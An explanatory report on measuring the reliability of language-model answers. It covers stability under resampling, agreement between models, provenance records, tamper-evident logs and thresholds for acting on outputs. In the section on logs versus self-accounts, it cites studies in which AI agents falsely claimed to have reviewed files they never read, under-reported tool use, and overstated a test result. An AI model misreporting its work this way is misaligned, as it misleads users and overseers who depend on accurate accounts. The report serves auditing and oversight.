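Agreement between repeated answers was a particularly poor guide to correctness for GPT-4.1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a study in which 53 people on a graduate course asked models in the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in every condition but never above 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. It was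 wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the error rate fell from 48% overall to 36% when agreement was strong.

Ding traced part of this agreement to the position of the options, which resampling does not change. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

### How much a stable answer should raise confidence

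Bayes' rule reconciles the evidence for and against stability:

P(correct | stable) = P(stable | correct) · P(correct) ÷ [P(stable | correct) · P(correct) + P(stable | wrong) · P(wrong)]

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 95% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong answers are stable. Of 1,000 answers, 760 are correct and stable, and 80 are wrong and stable. A stable answer is therefore correct with probability 760 ÷ 840, or 0.90. If 90% of wrong answers are stable instead of 40%, 180 answers are wrong and stable, and the probability falls to 0.81, which is almost the same as the 0.80 for an answer whose stability hasn't been tested.

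A stable result multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by P(stable | correct) ÷ P(stable | wrong), which is about 2.4 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. This ratio is high for questions where a model that lacks the answer has to guess, and close to 1 for questions where it has learned a popular misconception.

The result also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model answers only 30% of a harder set of questions correctly, and 95% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong answers are again stable, a stable answer is correct only about half the time.

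*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) gives real values for these quantities. Three models answered about 6,100 questions that required a calculation from an extract of a company's filings. An answer counted as stable if eight resampled answers all matched it. The percentages below are approximate because some come from rounded figures.

| Model | All answers: correct | Correct answers: stable | Wrong answers: stable | Stable answers: correct | Unstable answers: correct |
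|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 92% | 62% | 77% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 85% | 44% | 80% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 50% | 13% | 85% | 47% |

Llama was the least accurate model, but its stable answers were the most reliable because its wrong answers were rarely stable. However, only about 35% of its answers were stable, compared with 82% for Qwen. A repeated answer can therefore be weaker evidence of correctness from a model that usually repeats itself than from one that often changes its answers. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the grades were wrong, so some stable answers graded as wrong may have been correct.

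Wang also tried to find the wrong answers among the stable ones by training a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. Its AUROC was 68% to 77%, compared with 55% to 63% for the best score based on the models' output. This is a useful gain, but it requires access to the model's weights. In a pilot test, a similar classifier reached about 63% on a model with random weights, presumably by picking up surface features of the text.

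Reasoning before answering changes two of the quantities in Bayes' rule. The Qwen3 models can write their reasoning first or answer directly, using the same weights. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the two modes in two sizes of model on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model had reasoned first. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

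When the model reasoned, the share of problems on which fewer than half of its answers were correct also fell, from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore makes wrong answers less common, but it also makes it easier for them to look stable. Althoubi found that taking the majority answer removed about a quarter of the errors on the mathematics problems, both with and without reasoning.

### Agreement between different models

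A second model with different weights may not share the first model's persistent errors, so comparing their answers can catch them. This works well if the models make their errors independently. Suppose two such models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. They are both right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time.

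Now suppose that whenever the first model is wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, a different wrong answer 20% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Each model can still be right 80% of the time overall. But they now give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions and are both right on 74%, so an answer they agree on is correct 88% of the time.

Models share errors, probably in part because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when they have the same developer or base architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so two of the best models may be less independent than two weaker ones.

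*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The paper concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. The comparison with people may overstate the difference, because the human figures come from other questions. Unexpected events also push all forecasters' errors in the same direction, even when the forecasters share no bias.

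The choice of second model matters a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on GPQA Diamond and measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. Among four illustrative pairs, this share ranged from 2% to 47%.

Tan and colleagues found that the much larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is a strict test of overlap between the models' errors, since Llama had to repeat the error in every sample. Open questions also allow more wrong answers than questions with four options, so two models are less likely to give the same one.

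If models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, provided that they interpreted the question in the same way. Agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct when the models come from different developers and there are many possible wrong answers. Even then, models that draw on the same outdated page can repeat its claims.

### Why an answer can be unstable without being wrong

A model can be unstable on questions it can answer correctly. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on rewordings of factual questions it had answered correctly. A single rewording led to a wrong answer 4.5% to 9.9% of the time, depending on the dataset and on which of two models wrote the rewordings. At least one of five rewordings led to a wrong answer for 12% to 26% of the questions. These rates are probably higher than users would see, because the researchers had trained the rewording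 models to find versions that cause errors. Another language model checked that the meaning stayed the same, and any mistakes it made would also have inflated the rates.

Retrieval can itself add instability. When Ganesh and colleagues gave their models retrieved documents, fewer answers were wrong, but some persistent errors became unstable answers. Rewording a question often changed which document the search returned, especially for questions with unstable answers.

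An answer may also vary because the question has more than one reasonable meaning. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the team win the championship?", which names neither the team nor the championship. Two different years could both be correct for different teams. Ganesh and colleagues noticed something similar on TruthfulQA, where Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers varied mostly on questions that needed clarification or had an unusual correct answer, such as "I have no comment".

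In the sports experiment, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast each answered once with the total length of American football games, including stoppages, instead of the playing time. Because two models from different companies made the same mistake, the engineer suspected the wording of the question.

Instability is poor evidence that a question is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues gave three models questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, and measured how much the answers varied under resampling. On text questions, three measures of this variation distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 49% to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. One likely reason is that a model often chooses the same interpretation every time, so its answer is stable even though the user may have meant something else.

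Rewording a question with a language model can also hide the ambiguity, because the new wording may keep only one meaning. So Chen and colleagues used fixed rules instead, such as replacing a word with a synonym or "who's" with "who is". This raised the AUROC to between 50% and 65%, which is still too low to rely on for a single question.

A person can often do better by reading the conflicting answers and looking for an interpretation of the question that would make each one correct. If one answer gives the year a club won its national league and another gives the year it won a European cup, the person can name the competition and ask again. If the answers then agree, the wording probably caused the conflict. Any conflict that remains probably comes from the model's uncertainty about the fact.

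## What should be recorded for each output?

An output record is structured data, stored with an answer, that lists the checks people or software ran on it, the results, and which checks nobody ran. It lets later readers see what earlier checks found about the answer's sources, dates and stability. They can then repeat a check instead of trusting the original result. When a rule changes, software can also search the records for every answer that cites the outdated document.

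### The fields of a record

Each claim needs its own entry. The table shows an entry for the answer about court deference, in which a model cited a real 2019 summary of a rule that the Supreme Court has since overruled. A dagger marks a value invented for illustration, and the whole last column is illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | US courts must defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute | Claim-splitting software |
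| Date of use | 3 December 2026† | Software log |
| Model | Example Model, version of 1 October 2026† | Software log |
| Origin | One document in the model's input | Software log |
| Source | CRS summary, *Has Judicial Deference to Agency Regulatory Interpretations Reached Its Final Auer?* | Software log |
| Passage | The sentence containing "generally requires courts to defer" | LLM judge, with an exact text search |
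| Document hash | 9c41…e07b† | Software |
| Source dates | Published 2019, retrieved 3 December 2026† | Document and software log |
| Support | Passed, though the claim omits "generally" | LLM judge, version 2 |
| Validity interval | 1984 to 28 June 2024 | A lawyer, from the *Loper Bright* decision |
| Freshness | Failed | Software, from the dates above |
| Rewording | Passed: ten of ten versions gave the same answer† | Testing software |
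| Second source | Unresolved: the article is behind a paywall† | Software |
| Not run | Resampling, removal of the source, comparison with another model† | Software |

The record should include the passage the checker read and a hash of the page, because a web page can change after someone checks it. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. A reader can compare the page's current hash with the stored one to see whether the page has changed. If it has, the reader needs the stored passage to see what the checker read, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

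The record of the support verdict should include the judge's name, version and instructions, because some judges are stricter than others. The record of the stability result should include the rewordings, the formula and the threshold for a pass. It should also include the number of versions, because even ten matching answers are a small sample.

The freshness entry has to include the evidence for the end date, which here is a court decision that the cited summary doesn't mention. The entry applies to only one date of use. An entry made on 27 June 2024 would correctly show a pass, so a later checker should add a new entry and leave the old one in place.

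The record should list the checks that nobody ran, so that readers don't assume the output passed them. In this example, nobody removed the summary from the input to see whether the answer changed, so the record doesn't show that the model relied on the summary. The record also omits an overall score, because averaging the passes for support and rewording with the failure for freshness would give 67% and hide the failure that makes the answer unusable.

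### Why "unresolved" needs its own status

Suppose a report has ten citations. Six pass the support check, one fails, and three lead to pages that the software can't open. Counting those three as failures gives a support rate of 60%, and counting them as passes gives 90%. If the record gives them a separate status, readers can see that the rate lies between those figures and which three pages to open. The record should also state why a check was inconclusive, because a paywall, a crashed judge and an ambiguous passage need different remedies.

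Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the same idea to claims about what an agent did, such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that claim as worded. Zhao requires the claimant to specify four things before anyone reads the logs: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim is then judged supported, contradicted or undecidable.

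In Zhao's constructed example, an agent sent emails with attachments outside a firm in March. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each email beforehand through an authorization server, which logs the approval. For one email, the mail gateway logged a delivery but the server's complete log held no approval, so that email alone contradicts the claim. For another, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so that email is undecidable.

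If two histories leave the same surviving records, but a person approved the email in only one of them, a rule that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where nobody approved the email, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

A single violation can contradict the March claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the logs captured every email. Likewise, in a freshness check, one later decision is enough to show that a legal rule has ended, but the rule should pass only if the search was wide enough to have found any such decision. An entry marked "passed" should therefore list the collections the checker searched and the date of the search.

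### Withholding approval without a quotation

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks medical bills. Ordinary code first finds the fee catalogue in force on the treatment date, then checks quantities and forbidden combinations. A language model then checks whether the clinical notes support each billed item, contradict it or lack required information.

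A verdict of support or contradiction counts only if the model quotes a passage word for word from the notes. Otherwise the software marks the basis for the decision as incomplete, which prevents approval. It stores the model's original verdict alongside the final one, so a reviewer can tell whether the model or the missing quotation determined the outcome.

Hölter and colleagues compared this contract with a single prompt that gave the model the notes and the whole catalogue and asked for a decision. They used 36 invented cases:

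| Model | Correct, contract | Correct, single prompt | Wrongly approved, contract | Wrongly approved, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Across the four models, the contract produced fewer correct outcomes (111 against 118) and fewer wrong approvals (6 against 16). Nearly all of the drop in wrong approvals came from medgemma, and each model ran only once, so the results don't establish that the contract is safer in general.

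The quotation rule also withheld 21 verdicts across two versions of the contract, and 19 of them were correct. In one case, the notes included an explicit statement that an examination had not taken place. Gemma correctly found a contradiction but gave no quotation, so the software recorded the case as impossible to evaluate instead of rejecting the bill.

A useless quotation can also easily satisfy the rule, which checks only that the quoted text appears in the notes, so even a single matching letter passes. The record for a research answer therefore needs both the result of an exact text search and a judge's verdict on whether the passage supports the claim.

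### Why a log is stronger evidence than a model's own account

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on what it calls execution provenance, a graph of an agent's run that links what the agent read, did and produced. The paper classifies these links by origin. The software around the model can log a link as it happens, for example that a search returned the CRS summary. A judge or a person can infer a link afterwards, for example that the summary supports the claim. The agent can also declare a link itself, for example by adding a citation. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest kind.

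A declared link is weak because the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text. A model can write "I checked that the rule is still in force" whether or not it searched for later decisions. An accurate log of tool calls contains such a search only if the software ran one.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents' final reports differ from the logs. They asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose that it had left files unread. Agents that falsely claimed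 a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

In an experiment in *The Civilization Framework* (2026), 107 of 212 answers in one condition reported fewer tool uses than the transcripts contained. A check that included the limit on tool use passed when it used the self-reports and failed when it used the transcripts.

Even an accurate report leaves out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) covers 5,115 agent sessions, in which the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the logged actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so much of the omission is ordinary summarising, but a report still can't replace a log.

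A log can confirm that an agent ran a test, but someone still has to judge whether the test supports the agent's claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

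### How much evidence is enough?

Storing everything that appeared on the screen may still leave out what a checker needs. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give an exact condition for enough evidence:

for all τ₁, τ₂: φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Two possible runs of a system, τ₁ and τ₂, may leave the same evidence, φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂), even though the true value of the claim differs between them, c(τ₁) ≠ c(τ₂). The evidence is then insufficient to determine the claim's true value, however it is later analyzed.

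Their experiments simulate hotel bookings between AI agents. Suppose a transcript shows that a guest accepted a room for $100, and someone claims that the guest gained $20 from the deal. The claim is true if the guest privately valued the room at $120 and had no better alternative, and false if the guest valued it at $150, but the transcript is the same in both cases.

Zhu and Chang examined 12 claims, eight about single transactions and four about whole experiments. Transcripts with outcomes determined none of the claims. Generic signed receipts also determined none, because a signature shows only that nobody has altered the stored data. A full record of one transaction, including the private values, determined six. Their complete format, which adds the plan and rules of the experiment, determined all 12. Because they designed the format for these claims, the last result shows that the design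 is consistent but not that it would suffice for other claims.

The condition also explains why a saved conversation is a poor output record. The same exchange about court deference could have taken place the day before or the day after the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine. Without a date and evidence of when the rule ended, a reader cannot tell whether the answer was valid.

Missing records can also make an output look more stable than it is. A tester could run 20 rewordings and save only the ten that agree. Zhu and Chang guard against this by signing a list of all planned runs before the first one starts. When they withheld one of 30 receipts, their software returned "inconclusive" for coverage, although the other 29 were valid. A tester can do the same by storing the list of rewordings before collecting any answers.

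The format may be hard for outsiders to apply. In an exploratory test, Zhu and Chang gave a language model their specification and asked it to predict the software's verdicts on 11 items, and it predicted three correctly.

### Labels on assertions and chains of sources

Some proposals would send part of the record along with the answer. In *Substrate Provenance Grammar*, Morrison (2026) suggests attaching a label to each assertion so that other software can read where the assertion came from. The label names a kind of source from a fixed list, such as a file or the history of a code repository, and can include an identifier and a time. An assertion with no such source is labelled "unverified-inference". If the system consulted its source too long ago, the label is "decayed-to-uncertainty".

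Receiving software can require labels from two different kinds of source before acting on an assertion, or three if the action affects anyone else. But Morrison specifies no cryptographic link between a label and its source, and warns recipients not to treat a label as evidence that the source confirms the assertion. A source counts towards the three only if the recipient consults it again.

Another problem is that the time limit measures how recently the system consulted the source rather than the source's freshness, so a 2019 summary opened a minute ago would meet it. The fixed list also has no label for an ordinary web page, although a downloaded copy could count as a file.

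Morrison's document is an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and submission does not give it the status of a standard. The draft expires on 27 February 2027 unless Morrison updates it, and it may be cited only as "work in progress", according to its notice.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) outlines a more ambitious system that would trace a claim through every source behind it. Software would split documents into single claims, follow their citations back to the original data and infer links that the authors left out. It would then rate each source, look for circular citations and store the results in public databases. A reader could select any claim and see the whole chain of sources. This would help detect sources that copy one another, which checking each citation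 separately can't do.

Forethought, a research organisation, sees no obvious technical obstacle but expects errors to accumulate. If software follows each link correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five links in a chain right only 59% of the time. Forethought also expects that full coverage would be expensive and that early users would be hard to attract, because the system is most useful once it covers a lot of text. People would put little trust in an AI answer without sources, which would give developers a reason to supply them.

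### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties cover only high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as biometric identification (Annex III), and some systems in products covered by EU product-safety law (Annex I). Article 12 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*) requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

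Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, require otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

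The Act requires much less than the record in the table. The guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to log, although Article 12 lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification. The general duty doesn't mention source passages, validity intervals or tests with reworded questions. Zhao points out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

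### Cost, privacy and misleading records

Running checks on an output takes far more computation than storing a record of it. Zhu and Chang's receipts took up 9.9 kilobytes per transaction and added 0.021% to the model's running time, while a single stability test can take dozens of queries. An organisation can log the model, documents and dates for every output and run the checks only on answers that someone intends to act on.

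The record can also expose information that the answer left out. A quotation from clinical notes may identify a patient, and a checker may need the hotel guest's private valuation to verify a claim about the deal. Hashing a short value doesn't hide it, because anyone can hash every possible value and find the match. A valuation in whole dollars up to 1,000 has only 1,000 possibilities. Zhu and Chang therefore mix a secret random number into each hash and encrypt the private data for an auditor. In their prototype, though, one operator held all the keys, so the auditor's access wasn't actually separate from the operator's.

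A record that looks complete but misleads is a harder problem. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies harnesses, the software that runs an agent's tools and writes its log. The harness SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and all 19 logs looked complete.

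Protecting a log against later changes doesn't ensure that it was accurate when written. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later edits can be detected. Dai and colleagues gave a harness such a chain, then made the harness leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the log was already false when the harness wrote it. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

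Their remedy is a second log. Separate software writes it as messages pass between the harness and the model, and as the harness starts programs or changes files. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms in 84 unaltered records. The second log needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the original, and 2.78 times as much in the form they used.

Even this log can contain a falsehood if the harness also gives the model false information. Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the harness's own log of messages. The log of messages therefore recorded a pass, but the log of programs still held the test's original exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

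## When do the measures justify acting on an output?

A person can act on an answer when the chance that it is correct is high enough for what is at stake. Suppose a lawyer saves one hour by relying on a correct answer and loses 19 hours by relying on a wrong one. If B is the gain, L is the loss and p is the probability that the answer is correct, relying on it gains pB − (1 − p)L hours on average. This is positive when

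p > L ÷ (B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If a wrong answer wasted only one hour, the threshold would be 0.5, and if it wasted 999 hours, the threshold would be 0.999. So the same answer can be reliable enough to use in an internal note but not in a court filing.

The formula assumes that the lawyer gains nothing by ignoring the answer. If asking a colleague instead would save half an hour overall, relying on the answer would have to save more than that on average, so the threshold rises to (19 + 0.5) ÷ 20, or 0.975.

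### When a further check is worth its cost

A check is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a check passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows how much of the lawyer's time the check is worth, given how likely the answer was to be correct beforehand.

| Probability before the check | Decision without the check | Decision with the check | Most time worth spending |
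|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Don't rely | Don't rely, whatever the result | None |
| 0.90 | Don't rely | Rely if it passes | 28.5 minutes |
| 0.98 | Rely | Rely if it passes | 15.3 minutes |
| 0.999 | Rely | Rely, whatever the result | None |

In the second row, 900 of every 1,000 answers are correct, and 855 of these pass. Of the 100 wrong answers, 20 pass. Relying on every answer that passes saves 855 hours and loses 380, a net gain of 475 hours, or 28.5 minutes per answer checked.

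The value of a check depends heavily on how many wrong answers it lets through. A stability test that passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would be worth only 5.7 minutes in the second row. If the model's errors are mostly persistent and 90% of wrong answers pass, a pass raises the probability of a correct answer only from 0.90 to 0.905, which is still below the threshold, so the test is worth nothing. For the answer about court deference, searching for later decisions would use the lawyer's time much better than trying more rewordings.

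### Turning results into probabilities

Applying the threshold rule requires a probability that the output is correct, and none of the three measures gives one. A self-consistency score of 0.9, for example, doesn't mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being correct. To get a probability, a tester calibrates the checks by running them on past answers that people have already marked as right or wrong, and counting how often answers with a given set of results were right. Calibration therefore requires known correct answers, even though the checks can be run without them.

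Suppose 120 of 200 labelled answers passed all three checks, and 108 of those 120 were correct. A new answer that passes all three then has about a 90% chance of being correct, with a 95% interval from about 83% to 94%. The lawyer, who needs a 95% chance, should not rely on it without a further check.

High thresholds require many labelled answers. Even if every labelled answer that passed were correct, the tester would need 59 of them to be 95% confident that the true rate of correct answers is above 95%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is above 99.9%. Few organisations will have thousands of labelled answers of the right kind, so when an error would be very serious, someone usually has to verify the answer itself.

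The tester also has to calibrate each model separately, because a stable answer is better evidence from some models than from others. Splitting the data further soon leaves too few cases in each group. Three checks that can each pass, fail or remain unresolved give 27 combinations of results, and some may not occur in the labelled data.

### Answering only some questions

In selective answering, a system answers a question if a calibrated score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. With a higher threshold, the system gives fewer answers, and a smaller share of them are wrong if the score is informative.

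Conformal risk control is a way to choose this threshold with a statistical guarantee. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, apply it to decisions about whether to release a model's answer, withhold it or pass the case on. In the simplest version, the tester has n labelled cases and chooses the least strict threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here k is the number of wrong answers that the system would release at that threshold, and α is the highest acceptable risk. Adding 1 to k allows for the next case also being a wrong answer that the system releases. With 999 labelled cases and an α of 5%, k can be at most 49.

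This guarantees that the chance of releasing a wrong answer to a new question is at most 5%. The 5% is an average over all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. Suppose the system receives 1,000 questions and releases 200 answers, of which 50 are wrong. It has released wrong answers to 5% of the questions, which meets the guarantee, but 25% of the released answers are wrong. A lawyer who relied on all 200 would save 150 hours from the correct answers and lose 950 from the wrong ones.

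The lawyer's rule depends on the error rate among released answers. If the system answers a fifth of the questions, keeping that rate at 5% requires a limit of about 1% on wrong answers as a share of all questions. A system that releases nothing meets any limit, so a tester should report the share of questions answered alongside the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of labelled cases the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose risk is above the limit.

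The method works with any score, however poor. Pang and colleagues propose one that measures agreement among several answers to the same question. Software converts each answer into an embedding and computes

E(i) = √[(cos²θᵢ₁ + cos²θᵢ₂ + … + cos²θᵢₙ) ÷ n]

where n is now the number of answers and θᵢⱼ is the angle between the embeddings of answers i and j. If four of five answers have identical embeddings and the fifth is unrelated, the four score 0.89 and the fifth scores 0.45. A persistent error would also score highly. The guarantee would still hold, because calibration counts such errors, but the threshold might have to be so strict that the system released very few answers.

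Calibrating on a model's outputs can take many queries, so Pang and colleagues also developed two versions that divide the labelled cases into batches. One resamples the cases within each batch and the other gives them random weights. Both replace the allowance for the next case with 1 ÷ (G + 1), where G is the number of batches. With 50 batches, this uses up about 2 of the 5 percentage points even if the system makes no errors. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, both versions stayed within the limit, and the one with random weights came closest to it. However, Pang and colleagues labelled answers with an automatic score of their similarity to reference answers, so the guarantee in these tests applies to that score, which may differ from a person's judgment of what is true.

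### When the questions change

Conformal risk control assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and their order carries no information. Suppose 80% of the labelled questions concern settled law and 20% concern rules that changed recently. At the chosen threshold, the system releases wrong answers to 1% of the settled questions and 21% of the others, so the overall risk is 5%. If a major ruling prompts more questions about changed rules and they come to make up half of the total, the risk rises to 11%, even with the same model and threshold.

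Even without a shift, someone who asks only about recently changed rules faces a 21% risk, although the system meets its 5% limit overall. The tester could set a separate threshold for each kind of question, but would need enough labelled cases of each kind.

Calibration labels can also become outdated. If a tester had calibrated a legal question-answering system in May 2024, answers that described *Chevron* deference as current law would have counted as correct. After 28 June those answers were wrong, even if people kept asking the same questions. The tester should therefore check the calibration set for freshness and regularly label a sample of recent answers to see whether the error rate has changed.

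### Four ways to combine the measures

People often reduce the three measures to one number when they don't have enough labelled data to calibrate every combination of results. The table shows four rules applied to three records. The scores in brackets are support, freshness and stability, in that order. The last rule requires at least 0.9 for support, 1 for freshness and 0.5 for stability.

| Rule | Court deference (1, 0, 1) | Unstable answer (1, 1, 0.6) | Middling answer (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
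|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Separate minimums | Fails on freshness | Passes | Fails on support and freshness |

Averaging hides the failed date in the court-deference answer, but the other three rules reject that answer. Those three rules give different results for the other two answers, partly because the scores are on different scales. Calling a stability of 0.6 lower than a support score of 0.8 means little, because the two scores measure different things.

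Setting a separate minimum for each measure avoids that comparison and shows which problem needs fixing. The minimums can also vary with the use. For example, a reader who plans to check the claim against the cited page can drop the stability requirement. But each added requirement rejects some good answers. If three independent checks each wrongly fail 10% of correct answers, together they reject about 27% of them.

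No rule for combining the scores can correct a bad measurement. If the freshness score for the court-deference answer was based on a decay estimate of 0.92 instead of the date of the Supreme Court's decision, the average would be 0.97, and the product and the lowest score would both be 0.92.

A 2025 proposal calculates the overall confidence in an answer by multiplying three separate confidences: how well the training data cover the topic, how close the question is to those data, and how stable the answer is. A question about the wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit gets 95% for each, or 86% overall. A question about whether someone's symptoms mean Lyme disease gets 95%, 25% and 50%, or 12% overall.

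Multiplying the three confidences gives the chance that all three conditions hold only if the conditions are independent. They probably aren't. When training data on a topic is sparse, questions tend to lie far from the data and answers tend to vary, so multiplying can penalise the same weakness three times. When each condition holds 80% of the time, all three hold 51% of the time if they are independent, 80% if they always fail together, and 40% if no two ever fail together. The three confidences alone are not enough to determine which figure is right.

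Adding measures also lowers the product. Ten confidences of 95% multiply to 60%, so an answer with ten excellent results would look worse than an answer with only one. Even a correct figure for all three conditions would not be the probability that the answer is right, since a model can be generally accurate on a topic and still repeat a popular misconception. The proposal's author offered the numbers only as illustrations and acknowledged that the factors are related.

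### How NASA grades simulations

NASA has faced the same choice between rules in grading computer simulations. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, it developed a standard for them, NASA-STD-7009. Babula, Bertch and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, describe the version issued in 2008 and apply it to a model of vibrations in the James Webb Space Telescope. The standard grades eight factors from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4:

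| Factor | Question | Score for the telescope model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did the developers implement the model correctly? | 1.3 |
| Validation | How well do its results match reference data? | 3.0 |
| Input pedigree | How good are the current input data? | 3.0 |
| Results uncertainty | What is the uncertainty in the results? | 2.3 |
| Results robustness | How thoroughly do the analysts know what the results are sensitive to? | 2.3 |
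| Use history | Have people used the model successfully before? | 4.0 |
| Management | How well did the team manage the process? | 3.0 |
| People qualifications | How qualified were the people? | 4.0 |

Input pedigree resembles provenance. Results robustness resembles sensitivity, but it grades how much the analysts know about the sensitivities, not how small they are. There is no separate factor for freshness.

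Drafts of the standard took a weighted average of the factors. During the final review, NASA's Engineering Management Board replaced it with the lowest score, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The telescope model therefore got 1.3 overall, although its average was 2.9. These scores were projected on the assumption that all the planned tests and reviews would go well.

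The model ran on a commercial program, and the score was low because the team had not asked the vendor for its test records and so couldn't show that the program met the second level for verification. No one had found a fault. The same program earned a 4 for its use history because the aerospace industry relies on it widely. A user of a closed language model is in a similar position, since missing evidence lowers the grade just as bad evidence would. The standard's zero covers both cases, and an output record with a separate "unresolved" status would distinguish them.

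The 2008 rule required reports to decision-makers to include the overall score, all eight factor scores, the best estimate of the result, its uncertainty and any caveats, such as a violated assumption. Babula and colleagues stress that the scale measures only factors that affect someone's judgment of credibility, not credibility itself.

The standard also applied the weakest-link principle within a factor. According to Myers, Young and colleagues (2015), in *Can Simulation Credibility Be Improved Using Sensitivity Analysis*, it graded all the inputs by the poorest input data. They argue that this can be too pessimistic and undermine decision-makers' trust in sound predictions, and they propose accounting for how sensitive the result is to each input.

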